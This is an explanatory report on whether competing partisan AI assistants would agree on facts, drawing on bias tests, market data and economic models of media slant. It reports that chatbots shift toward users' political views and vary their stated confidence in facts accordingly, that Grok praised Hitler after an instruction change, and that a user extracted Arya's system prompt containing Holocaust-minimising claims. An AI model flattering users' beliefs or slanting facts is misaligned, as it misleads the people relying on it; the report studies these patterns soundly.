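# Would Competing Partisan AI Assistants Agree on the Facts?

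## What partisan assistants are and what it means for them to agree on facts

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are chatbots that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to write by predicting text. People ask them political questions as well as practical ones. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* cites a 2025 survey in which about one in five Americans were already asking ChatGPT about politics.

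A partisan assistant is an AI chatbot that its maker builds, configures or markets to favour one political side. Clear examples are Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, and Truth Search, the search tool on Donald Trump's network Truth Social. ChatGPT leans left on most tests, but OpenAI does not sell it as a product for the left, so it does not meet the definition. Elon Musk's Grok is a borderline case because Musk promotes it as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke" rather than as conservative.

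Competition between assistants with different leanings could leave their users with the same set of facts or with two different sets. The assistants could also give the same answer when asked about the same claim but otherwise tell their users quite different things. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thought it was unclear in 2025 whether the market would end up with many models competing on ideology or a few large ones designed to appear neutral.

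In this report, "facts" are claims about the world that public evidence can show to be true or false. For example, we can check whether the House of Representatives impeached Trump twice, but not whether he deserved it. Checkable claims are sometimes hard to tell apart from other statements, and Hall calls it "enormously difficult" to decide where a question is empirical and the evidence is settled. An assistant's verdict is its answer to whether a claim is true, false or impossible to verify.

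### Where a political leaning enters an assistant

Developers make an assistant in stages, and it can pick up a political leaning at any of them. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, so it can easily reproduce outlooks that are common in that text. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots partly to this stage, because Reddit and Wikipedia supply a plurality of the training text. Grok also often argues for left-leaning positions, although its owner wants the opposite of a "woke" chatbot. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests this is likely because Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs.

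Pretraining probably doesn't fully explain why language models lean left. Researchers generally find a stronger leftward lean after post-training, which uses examples and ratings to shape how a model answers. Post-training can push a model in either direction. David Rozado, who studies political bias in language models, used politically biased training data to steer two experimental models, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, to chosen places on the political spectrum.

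Writing a system prompt takes less work than training a model. The prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user writes anything, and the developer can rewrite it in minutes. In 2024 someone coaxed Arya, Gab's assistant, into listing its instructions. In the list, which downes.ca reproduces, the model was told that it was against vaccines, that climate change was a scam and that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated". If the list is accurate, Gab gave Arya answers to factual questions as well as opinions, since the last two instructions are claims that can be checked.

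Retrieval means looking up documents, usually on the web, and answering from them. Whoever controls the list of permitted documents has some control over the answer. Truth Search runs on the answer engine of Perplexity, an AI search company. A Perplexity spokesperson told the news site Axios that Truth Social would have set any limit on Truth Search's sources. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) found that Fox News was the only source or the most frequent one in every answer it obtained from Truth Search.

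Outsiders often cannot tell which stage produced a leaning. In July 2025 a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. Brookings considers post-training the most likely source of Grok's political changes, but a new system prompt would explain an overnight switch at least as well. Arya's leaning is also hard to trace from outside, because Gab has published nothing about how it trained or moderated the model, according to Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism.

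### The market at the end of 2026

Almost everyone who uses an assistant uses a general one. The firm Graphite estimated that six chatbots had 76 billion web and app sessions in September 2026, 61.35 billion of them on ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek each had less than a tenth of the total.

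Google is much closer by number of users. Alphabet's chief executive announced in late October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Gizmodo's *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed* reports that these are monthly users and that ChatGPT had passed the same mark earlier. A person who opens Gemini once a month counts as a full user but adds only one session, which may explain much of the difference.

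The trend also depends on the measure. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports web traffic data in which ChatGPT's share fell in the year to May 2026 while Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity grew fast. Graphite's estimate, which includes apps but leaves out Meta AI, shows ChatGPT's sessions rising again from July.

The openly conservative products are far smaller than these. Truth Social as a whole averaged 260,000 daily users in September 2026, down from 420,000 in June 2025, according to Similarweb figures cited in Yemi's *Trump's Truth Social hits rock bottom as users flee and stock crashes*. Truth Search is one feature of that network, so its daily audience there can hardly be larger. The best available number for Gab is an old estimate, given by Surf Wiki, of 100,000 active users in 2022, which also covers the whole network rather than Arya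 alone.

Both companies advertise the politics of their products. Trump Media's chief executive, Devin Nunes, presented the search tool as a way to make Truth Social a more vital part of the "Patriot Economy", as quoted in eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity*. Blue Square Alliance reports that Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, told users by email that Arya was the only model to test consistently in the right-wing quadrant of a popular political quiz.

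The left has no commercial counterpart of any noticeable size. Rozado's Leftwing GPT was a research model and never a product. Perhaps progressive users find too little to object to in the general assistants to want one of their own. As of December 2026, the competition is mostly between a handful of very large general assistants whose leanings differ somewhat, and partisan assistants are a small part of it.

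### How far apart the products are in their opinions

The Washington Post compared six models, including Arya, in June 2026. It asked them questions from an earlier study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers and requested 30-word answers. Personalization, which adapts answers to what an assistant remembers or infers about its user, was off. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder.

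| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Stanford and Dartmouth study asked thirty questions, and every share in the table fits a whole number of answers out of thirty, so small gaps mean little. Grok's apparent tilt to the left amounts to twelve answers against ten. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is more meaningful, at twenty-five one-sided answers against two.

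Arya, which Gab advertises as right-wing, gave fifteen answers with only a left-leaning position and one with only a right-leaning position, although Brookings had placed it at the far right in 2025 using multiple-choice quizzes. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, and a quiz that forces a choice may also bring out a leaning that a short free answer does not. Grok was uneven across topics. On trans rights it took only a right-leaning position, which matched Musk's, and The Decoder reads this as a sign of deliberate intervention on particular topics.

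The scoring has a weakness too. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model could mention arguments from both sides every time and still always pick the left-wing policy when asked to choose. The Post's method would score such a model as balanced. The method also rewards a model for finding a second side to any question. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

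The questions came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), in which 10,007 Americans, rather than a reporter, compared answers from 24 models in pairs and made 180,126 assessments in all. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Participants rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as far from neutral as Google's, and xAI's as the second most slanted.

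Hall reports that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Grok came out as the most left-leaning of the major models. Less than a year later, the Post found that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model it tested. The methods differ, so changes in the model don't account for the whole shift, but it would be unwise to treat any product's leaning as fixed.

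### Why a test of opinions does not measure agreement on facts

Westwood and colleagues chose topics that mostly depend on "value-laden tradeoffs that cannot be resolved with facts". Asked about the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. A Google model, prompted to be neutral, set out strong arguments on both sides. Readers saw a clear political difference between these two kinds of answer. The two models could still give the same number of executions last year and the same account of the research on deterrence.

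Matching opinions do not imply agreement on the facts either. Two assistants might both oppose the death penalty, one because it believes executions do not deter murder and the other because it believes they do but are still wrong. So the table above cannot show whether Arya and ChatGPT would agree on a checkable claim, and it could not show this even if their answers matched in all six rows.

Opinions and facts sometimes overlap. The Decoder observes that on some of the Post's topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, so demanding balance there means demanding that a fact be treated as an opinion. Factual errors and political bias can still be counted separately, as the evaluation company Forum AI did when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. Bloomberg Government's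 *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that Grok's rate was nearly 52 percent and that its biased answers leaned mostly right, while those of the other three leaned left.

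Error rates alone do not show how often two assistants agree. If the four chatbots answered the same number of election questions, the three other than Grok erred in about 31 percent of their answers on average. If a chatbot with that average rate erred only on questions that Grok also got wrong, exactly one of the two would be wrong on 21 percent of the questions. If their errors never coincided, exactly one would be wrong on 83 percent. Finding the true figure within that range requires comparing the two assistants claim by claim.

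### Four levels of agreement

Two assistants can agree in their verdicts, the confidence they state, their emphasis and the sources they cite. They can also agree in some of these ways but not others. For example, when both American parties quote an official statistic selectively, assistants aligned with each party could cite the same source but differ in emphasis.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly consumer price index stood at 261.6 in January 2021, when Joe Biden took office, 296.3 in June 2022, and 317.7 in January 2025, when he left. Prices therefore rose by 21 percent over his four years in office, and by 7 percent between June 2022 and January 2025. The inflation rate, the change in the index over the preceding twelve months, was 1.4 percent in January 2021, 9.1 percent in June 2022 and 3.0 percent in January 2025. Republicans tended to quote the total rise in prices since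 Biden's inauguration, while Democrats tended to quote the fall in the inflation rate since the summer of 2022.

**Verdict.** Both sides also made claims that the index refutes. Biden said in May 2024 that inflation had been 9 percent when he came to office. Trump said repeatedly that inflation under Biden was the worst in the country's history, although the rate had passed 20 percent in 1920. Two assistants agree at this level if each marks both claims false. If a conservative assistant marked only Trump's claim true and a progressive one marked only Biden's true, they would disagree, and both would show slant, which is how far a source's reports depart from its evidence in favor of one side.

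Two assistants can agree that a claim is true but state different levels of confidence in it. Suppose both accept that prices rose by 21 percent over Biden's term, but the second adds that official figures are unreliable and that the true number could be very different. A test that records only "true" or "false" would score this as full agreement, even though the users would come away with different beliefs. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a figure will rely on it in an argument or a decision where someone who is 60 percent sure may not.

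**Emphasis** is the choice of which true facts to mention and how prominently. It matters most when the user asks an open question, such as how inflation went under Biden. One assistant might answer that prices rose by 21 percent and that inflation reached 9.1 percent, while the other might answer that inflation fell from 9.1 percent to 3.0 percent. Every figure is correct, and each assistant would confirm the other's figures if asked. But a reader of the first answer could easily think that prices were still rising fast in January 2025, and a reader of the second could think that prices had fallen, when they had only begun to rise more slowly. A test that asks both assistants about the same list of claims would not reveal either misunderstanding.

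**Sources.** Both assistants could link to the Bureau's own release, or one could link to Fox Business and the other to National Public Radio (NPR), with the same number in each article. Axios got a result like the second case in August 2025, when it put seven questions to Truth Search and the public version of Perplexity, including whether Trump lost the 2020 election, what crimes he had been convicted of, and whether Hillary Clinton had ever been charged with a crime. Most of the answers were broadly similar, but the two tools had no sources in common. Truth Search drew on Fox News, Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times, while Perplexity drew on a range that included Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico.

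The Axios comparison used only seven questions, one of which was whether a new film was any good, and Axios did not score the answers. Perplexity's engine wrote both sets of answers, so their similarity is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between assistants with separately trained models and separate sources would be. The difference in links also matters because a user who follows one reads a whole article, with that outlet's emphasis, and may go on to the next. When a writer for the Columbia Journalism Review asked Truth Search in 2026 for the latest news on the Iran war, all ten sources it cited were from Fox News.

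## The case that competition leads assistants to the same facts

In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. A user of Musk's social network, X, asked Musk's AI assistant, Grok, whether the video supported that claim. Grok contradicted Musk, according to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). The journalist Dylan Matthews reports in *Pro-social media* that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 answered questions about the shooting in much the same way, with perhaps a few more caveats.

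Matthews expects this to be the normal case. He divides communication technologies into diverging ones, such as the printing press and social media, which expose people to more varied accounts of the world than they had before, and converging ones, which bring those accounts closer together. His example of a converging technology is American network television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, and he thinks language models resemble it.

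The philosopher Dan Williams built on this idea in his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to 3 March 2026. Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the general public and that language models are moving some of it back, which he calls "technocratising". According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which experts would assemble the facts and explain them to citizens.

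Matthews calls his view a "provisional theory". Hvylya reports that Williams calls his own "highly speculative" and says it comes mostly from his experience using language models. They are comparing assistants with social media, so they could be right even if competing assistants disagreed fairly often, as long as the assistants disagreed less than people's feeds do. They and others who share their view give four main reasons for it.

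### Shared training text

After pretraining, a model gives higher probability to answers that appeared often and consistently in its training data. Models that different companies train on much the same web pages, books and newspapers should therefore start out giving much the same answers. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI as a centralizing technology, adds that this text is weighted towards established sources. In the data behind two older models, Google's T5 and Meta's Llama, the largest sources were Google Patents, Wikipedia, the document site Scribd, the New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals.

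The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather called language models "consensus machines" in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* (November 2025). He thinks post-training and retrieval also push them toward consensus. Post-training tends to narrow many plausible replies to one safe, helpful reply, and retrieval moves the answer toward whatever the retrieved documents support. In his experience, a user has to try hard to make an assistant cast doubt on well-established climate science. Even Grok was surprisingly consistent on climate change, vaccines and evolution.

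But companies can handle both of the later steps differently. Raters with different preferences would reward different replies, and an assistant whose search tool returns mostly Fox News will move toward what Fox News reports. Shared pretraining text also explains less about the Minneapolis shooting than Matthews suggests. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were all released before it happened, so they couldn't have learned about it in pretraining. They probably agreed because they interpreted the same images and reports in similar ways. So for events in the news, agreement depends heavily on which reports each assistant looks up.

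### Few producers

The Argument points out that training a leading model takes so much computing power that only the largest companies and states can afford it. The companies also hire from the same pool of a few thousand researchers, most of whom studied at the same institutions and many of whom move between companies. The companies are therefore likely to build models in similar ways.

Matthews uses television to explain why the number of producers matters. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the American sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. A channel gains by standing out when it competes with dozens of others, but the three networks had little to gain from being different, and their programmes ended up very similar. Vox adds that each network wanted the broadest possible audience, which discouraged unusual viewpoints, and that all three relied on officials and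 credentialed experts.

The same history shows that agreement does not guarantee truth. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Matthews concludes that the networks converged on a limited and slanted consensus. The Argument accepts that a shared reality may be false, and Williams accepts that expert opinion is often biased and wrong.

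This second reason is weakened by the fact that adapting a model costs far less than training one. Trump Media, for instance, could run Truth Search on Perplexity's engine. The Argument replies that a few companies still control production even when the outputs differ, much as a few institutions controlled the printing of very different books. That may be true, but users see only the outputs. If two assistants run on the same model with opposite instructions, their users could still learn different things.

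### Business customers who need accuracy

Vox gives the fullest version of the commercial argument. A social network sells its users' attention, so a popular falsehood loses it no money and may earn it some. AI companies mainly want to sell useful work. Law firms will not pay for inaccurate case summaries, and banks and consultancies will not pay for inaccurate work either. Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), likewise writes that the goal of selling expert-level intelligence "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content". He adds that a company risks its reputation, and possibly lawsuits, if its system gives dangerous or demonstrably false information.

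Business demand for accuracy can produce agreement on political facts only if a developer can't make a model that is accurate at work but slanted in private conversations. Vox concedes that a company could in principle build a model that is rigorous for businesses and flattering for everyone else. It doubts that this would work in practice, citing Grok's failure in July 2025, when the chatbot praised Hitler after a change to its instructions. Hausfather similarly argues that few large companies would want their brand associated with such a product.

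Business customers discourage slant less than the argument suggests. A law firm tests a model on case law and contracts, and would probably never notice a slanted answer about crime statistics. It would punish slant only if the slant also damaged the model's legal work. An AI company with few business customers also has less to lose. Vox warns that a company struggling in the business market might copy social media and make its model as flattering as possible.

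Hausfather expects the most powerful models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep giving mainstream answers to most companies and users, but he thinks second-tier models will be more slanted and will lead "motivated users" to less factual information. This prediction matches the market at the end of 2026. So although he is one of the main proponents of convergence, he does not expect the openly partisan assistants to converge.

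### One system instead of a feed for each person

A social network selects different posts for each user. Matthews, by contrast, describes language models as "centralized systems" that behave in basically the same way for everyone until a user gives them instructions or context. He cites an internal OpenAI study which found that about half of ChatGPT use was asking for information rather than producing something. If most of those questions come with little context, people with opposite politics who ask the same thing should get nearly the same answer.

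Hausfather makes a related comparison with web search. A search engine returns a list, in which a user who distrusts vaccines can easily find a page supporting that view. An assistant is designed to give the single best answer, which the user can still reject, but only knowingly.

Williams suggests why users might accept expert opinion from language models. People often resist human experts because being corrected feels like losing status. Language models deliver the same kind of opinion "without such status threats", as Hvylya quotes him, and can answer follow-up questions for as long as the user wants. Williams claims only an effect "at the margin". He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the information they get.

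A central system keeps people on the same facts only while it treats them alike. Matthews's main worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. He suspects that it becomes serious for only a minority of people, after very long conversations, but he admits that he does not know. Assistants also increasingly remember their users, so a model can now have plenty of context about a user even when the question itself includes none.

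### The Financial Times analysis and its critics

The data journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times in March 2026. According to Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of the simulated users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users to chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

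Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right on average, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left by similar amounts. All four drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, and Burn-Murdoch reports that they still did so when they had information about the user's politics. He also tested conspiracy theories, including claims about rigged elections and a link between vaccines and autism. The chatbots almost never agreed with these, although people who post on social media believe them more often than the population as a whole.

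The part of the analysis about conspiracy theories is the most relevant to checkable claims, since much of the rest measured views on policy.

In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch called the method "at best, questionable". He wrote that Burn-Murdoch calculated changes of opinion rather than observing them. Burn-Murdoch averaged each simulated user's first opinion with the chatbot's response, weighting the user at 80 percent and the chatbot at 20 percent. He justified this with a study of AI persuasion, but that study tested models instructed to persuade real people. The London School of Economics reports that some of the study's models had also been post-trained for persuasion, which made them up to 51 percent more convincing. An ordinary chat about taxes would probably move people less.

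The weighting makes some moderation almost automatic. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a chatbot always answers +2. If that answer gets a weight of 20 percent, a user who starts at +10 ends at 8.4, and one who starts at −10 ends at −7.6. Any answer less extreme than a hardliner's own view would move that user toward the center. A smaller weight, such as 5 percent, would reduce the movement but not reverse it, so this criticism casts more doubt on the estimated size of the effect than on its direction.

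People nearer the middle can move apart under the same rule. If a user at −1 talks to a chatbot that answers −3, and a user at +1 talks to one that answers +3, they end at −1.4 and +1.4, and the gap between them grows from 2 to 2.8. Burn-Murdoch's results have this pattern, since Grok pushed most people to the right and the other three chatbots pushed most people slightly to the left. If Republicans mostly used Grok and Democrats mostly used ChatGPT, the extremes could shrink while moderates in the two parties moved apart.

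*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, concluded that the survey questions exaggerated the differences between the parties, so that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. Its author reached this view after discussing the data with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky. The post also asked why opinions stayed so polarized after the conversations if chatbots bring people together. If Rosen-Birch describes the weighting correctly, it largely explains this, because a method that gives the starting opinion 80 percent of the weight will preserve most of the original pattern.

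Rosen-Birch also objected that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. That is unfair to the article, which reports a test with users whose politics the chatbot knew. But *AI Pandering*, another study with simulated users, seems to contradict that test's result. It found that chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. Depending on the user's politics, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

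Both results could be correct. Suppose a chatbot that starts at 0 shifts to +4 for a user at +10. It has moved toward the user, but under Burn-Murdoch's formula the user would still move to +8.8. The same chatbot might shift to −4 for a user at −10. Both users would count as moderated, even though the chatbot gave them quite different answers. Burn-Murdoch's findings are decent evidence that the main chatbots rarely endorse conspiracy theories, but much weaker evidence that users with opposite politics hear the same thing.

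### Reputation as a reason to report the truth

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) presents a mathematical model of how competition could make news sources more honest. The Journal of Political Economy published it in 2006, long before chatbots, but the model applies to any source whose quality users cannot observe directly. In the model, sources slant their reports toward what readers already believe, even though readers only want the truth and sources only want a reputation for accuracy.

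This happens because a reader has to judge a source by its reports. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper is unreliable, so the newspaper may prefer to ignore good evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey in which nearly 30 percent of conservatives, but under 15 percent of liberals, believed all or most of what Fox News reported. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio.

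A simplified example shows how strong the temptation is. A question has two possible answers, R and L, and the reader thinks R is 80 percent likely to be correct. The reader also thinks the source has a 50 percent chance of being good. A good source is always right, and a bad one picks R or L with equal probability.

Before the source reports, the reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is good and will report R (0.5 × 0.8), and a 25 percent chance that it is bad and will report R (0.5 × 0.5). If the source reports R, the probability that it is good is therefore 0.40 / 0.65, or 62 percent. If it reports L, the probability is 0.10 / 0.35, or 29 percent. If the reader later learns the truth, a correct report raises the source's reputation to 0.50 / 0.75, or 67 percent, and a wrong one reduces it to zero, because a good source never errs.

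| Report | Reader never learns the truth | Truth turns out to be R | Truth turns out to be L |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 62% | 67% | 0% |
| L | 29% | 0% | 67% |

Suppose a fallible source knows that the answer is L. Let *m* be the chance that the reader later learns the truth. If the source reports L, its expected reputation is 0.29(1 − *m*) + 0.67*m*. If it reports R, its expected reputation is 0.62(1 − *m*). Honest reporting therefore gives the source a higher expected reputation when *m* is above about one third.

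The threshold depends on what the reader believes and how sure the source is. If the reader were 95 percent sure of R, the chance of checking would have to be 46 percent for the source to report L honestly. With the original reader and a source only 75 percent sure of L, it would have to be about 50 percent. Strong beliefs and uncertain evidence, both present in many political disputes, each make slant more likely.

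This calculation holds the reader's inferences fixed. In the full model, readers know that ordinary sources have a reason to slant, so they give less credit to reports that match their expectations. As a result, ordinary sources slant only some of the time. If a reader is 80 percent sure of R and there is no later checking, Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula implies that a source whose evidence is right 90 percent of the time would report R for about 23 percent of its L findings. If its evidence were right 99 percent of the time, it would do so for only about 3 percent of them.

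That result suggests that assistants will have less reason to slant their answers as they become more accurate, which supports the case for convergence. An assistant that is nearly always right already reports what readers expect from a good source.

Competition matters in the model because rivals can expose a false report. If each independent rival had a one in ten chance of reaching the reader in the example with the truth, four rivals would raise the chance that the reader learns it to 34 percent, just enough to make honest reporting the better strategy. The rivals must have separate owners. When one owner controls them all and their reputations depend on one another, each confirms what the others have reported, and adding more rivals doesn't make reports more honest.

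Two of the other reasons for expecting agreement also make it harder for rivals to correct each other's errors. When there are only a few producers, uniform answers are more likely, but fewer independent rivals can catch an error. Assistants trained on the same text may learn the same mistake, and then they cannot correct each other. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the checking firms learn the truth with certainty.

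They also examine a market with two firms and two groups of readers who have opposite beliefs. Both firms may report honestly and share the readers evenly, or every reader may choose one honest firm. When checking is weak, each group may instead have its own firm, which slants toward that group. Competition alone does not determine which outcome occurs, but the third disappears once the chance of checking is high enough.

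Gentzkow and Shapiro offer suggestive evidence. Weather forecasts, which everyone can check the next day, are very reliable. When forecasters give a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains about 20 percent of the time. Sports editors at the New York Times did not favour the two New York football teams overall in their predictions from 1994 to 2000, although local readers would presumably have enjoyed it. Gentzkow and Shapiro also studied 74 local television stations before the 2000 presidential election. In cities with more news stations, the stations gave George W. Bush and Al Gore more equal speaking time. Each extra station was associated with a drop in imbalance of about a third of a standard deviation, though equal time measures emphasis more than accuracy.

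### Which political claims meet the test

Competing assistants are most likely to stay honest when the truth will soon become public and users will see and accept it. For most people, these conditions hold for who won a House seat, whether a bill passed and next month's inflation figure. They also hold for many claims about the past with a simple public record, such as whether a court convicted a politician. An assistant that got these wrong would risk its reputation even with users who liked the wrong answer.

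Gentzkow and Shapiro expect more bias in reports on foreign wars, the effects of rival tax policies and the scientific evidence on global warming, where outcomes are hard to observe or come long after the report. A user may never learn whether a tax cut caused growth or merely came before it. If the user does find out, the assistant's developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

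The reputation model also requires users to believe corrections. Courts and recounts settled the 2020 presidential election, but someone who believes the courts were corrupt won't accept their rulings as the truth. If a correction reaches half of an assistant's users and half of those believe it, the effective chance of checking is 25 percent, which is below the threshold in the example. A partisan assistant can therefore have good reason to slant a claim even when the claim is easy to check in principle.

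AI may make checking more common. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page argues that citizens could use AI agents to compare what politicians say with the evidence and with their earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise. A user could check an assistant's answer just as easily by putting the same question to a rival. That would make almost any false claim that can be checked against a public record more likely to be exposed, but only to people who ask a second assistant and are willing to believe it over the first.

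## The case that competition splits assistants on facts

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation, readers want only the truth, so better checking makes sources more honest. Checking helps much less if readers also enjoy hearing that they are right, because they may know that a source slants its reports and still prefer it. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) concludes that competition for such readers makes news cheaper but can make the slant worse.

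Their example is a rise in American unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, which two newspapers report differently without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work, quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the old rate. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports a rise of just 0.2 percent, quotes a cheerful stock market strategist and leaves out the new rate.

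### How much a source slants

A source learns some data, *d*, about how well the economy is doing, where positive numbers are good news. It publishes a report *n* = *d* + *s*, where *s* is the slant. A reader with belief *b* then gets

*U* = *ū* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

where *ū* is the basic value of having news and *P* is the price. The term χ*s*² is the cost of slant, since it takes time and effort to work out the truth behind a slanted report. The term φ(*n* − *b*)² is the displeasure of reading something far from what one believes. So φ measures the strength of belief confirmation, the satisfaction people take in hearing that what they already think is right. Mullainathan and Shleifer base it on psychological research which found that people remember information better when it fits their beliefs and find it less credible when it doesn't.

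Suppose the source wants to please readers whose belief is *B*. It chooses *s* to make χ*s*² + φ(*d* + *s* − *B*)² as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 2χ*s* + 2φ(*d* + *s* − *B*) = 0, which gives

*s* = φ/(χ + φ) × (*B* − *d*).

The report is then a weighted average of the belief and the data, with weight φ/(χ + φ) on the belief and χ/(χ + φ) on the data.

If φ equals χ, each gets half the weight. Suppose the data are 0.2, which is mildly good news. A source aimed at readers who believe +1 adds a slant of 0.4 and reports 0.6. A source aimed at readers who believe −1 adds a slant of −0.6 and reports −0.4. One audience reads that the economy is doing well and the other that it is doing badly.

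The data have the same weight in both reports, so they cancel when one report is subtracted from the other. The gap between the reports is φ/(χ + φ) times the distance between the two beliefs, or 1 in this example. If the data had been 0.8, the reports would have been 0.9 and −0.1, still 1 apart. This weakens the argument that assistants will agree because they learn from the same text, since the two sources in the model always have identical data and still report different values.

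The gap does depend on how costly slant is. The table keeps the data at 0.2 and the beliefs at +1 and −1.

| Cost of slant (χ) compared with φ | Report to readers at +1 | Report to readers at −1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| 4 times as large | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| 9 times as large | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 99 times as large | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.02 |

If readers take no pleasure in confirmation at all, φ is zero and no source slants, however many or few there are.

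### Why divided readers matter more than the number of sellers

If every reader believes +1, a single newspaper would report 0.6, because these readers like that best. A second newspaper could not attract them by being more accurate, so it could compete only on price. Both would report 0.6, and the price would fall to zero. The same holds for any larger number of newspapers. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that foreign affairs may be like this when most of a country shares a view of another country. Competing sources would then agree with each other but all be slanted.

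Now suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1. A single newspaper slants its reports toward the average belief, 0, as long as readers are not too far apart. When the data is 0.2, it reports 0.1, because even a reader in the middle dislikes having to change their mind. Every reader still gets the same version of the facts. If beliefs are too far apart, the newspaper leaves some readers unserved.

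Two newspapers facing the same divided readers instead aim at +1.5 and −1.5, beyond the views of their most extreme readers, and report 0.85 and −0.65. Even a reader at +1 would have preferred a report of 0.6.

They do this to keep prices high. When two newspapers are similar, a small discount by one takes many readers from the other, so both have to charge little. If φ and χ are both 1 and the newspapers aim at equal distances from the centre, the price each can charge equals the distance between their targets. Each charges 2 at +1 and −1, and 3 at +1.5 and −1.5, with half the readers in both cases. A newspaper that moved further out alone would lose too many readers in the middle. Mullainathan and Shleifer's formulas imply that a newspaper that moved from 1.5 to 1 or 2 while its rival stayed put would lose about 2 percent of its profit.

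They warn that a new partisan outlet could therefore push an existing moderate one the other way. There was little sign of this when Brookings tested seven assistants in autumn 2025. Arya and Truth Search had entered the market, but the mainstream assistants other than Grok had not moved much from where earlier research placed them. The two newcomers were probably too small to affect anyone's pricing.

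A more serious difficulty is that most people use assistants for free, and Mullainathan and Shleifer note that price competition is key to their results. If two free sources compete only for audience size, each gains by moving toward the other, because it keeps the readers on its own side and wins some of those in between. Both end up in the middle and report 0.1.

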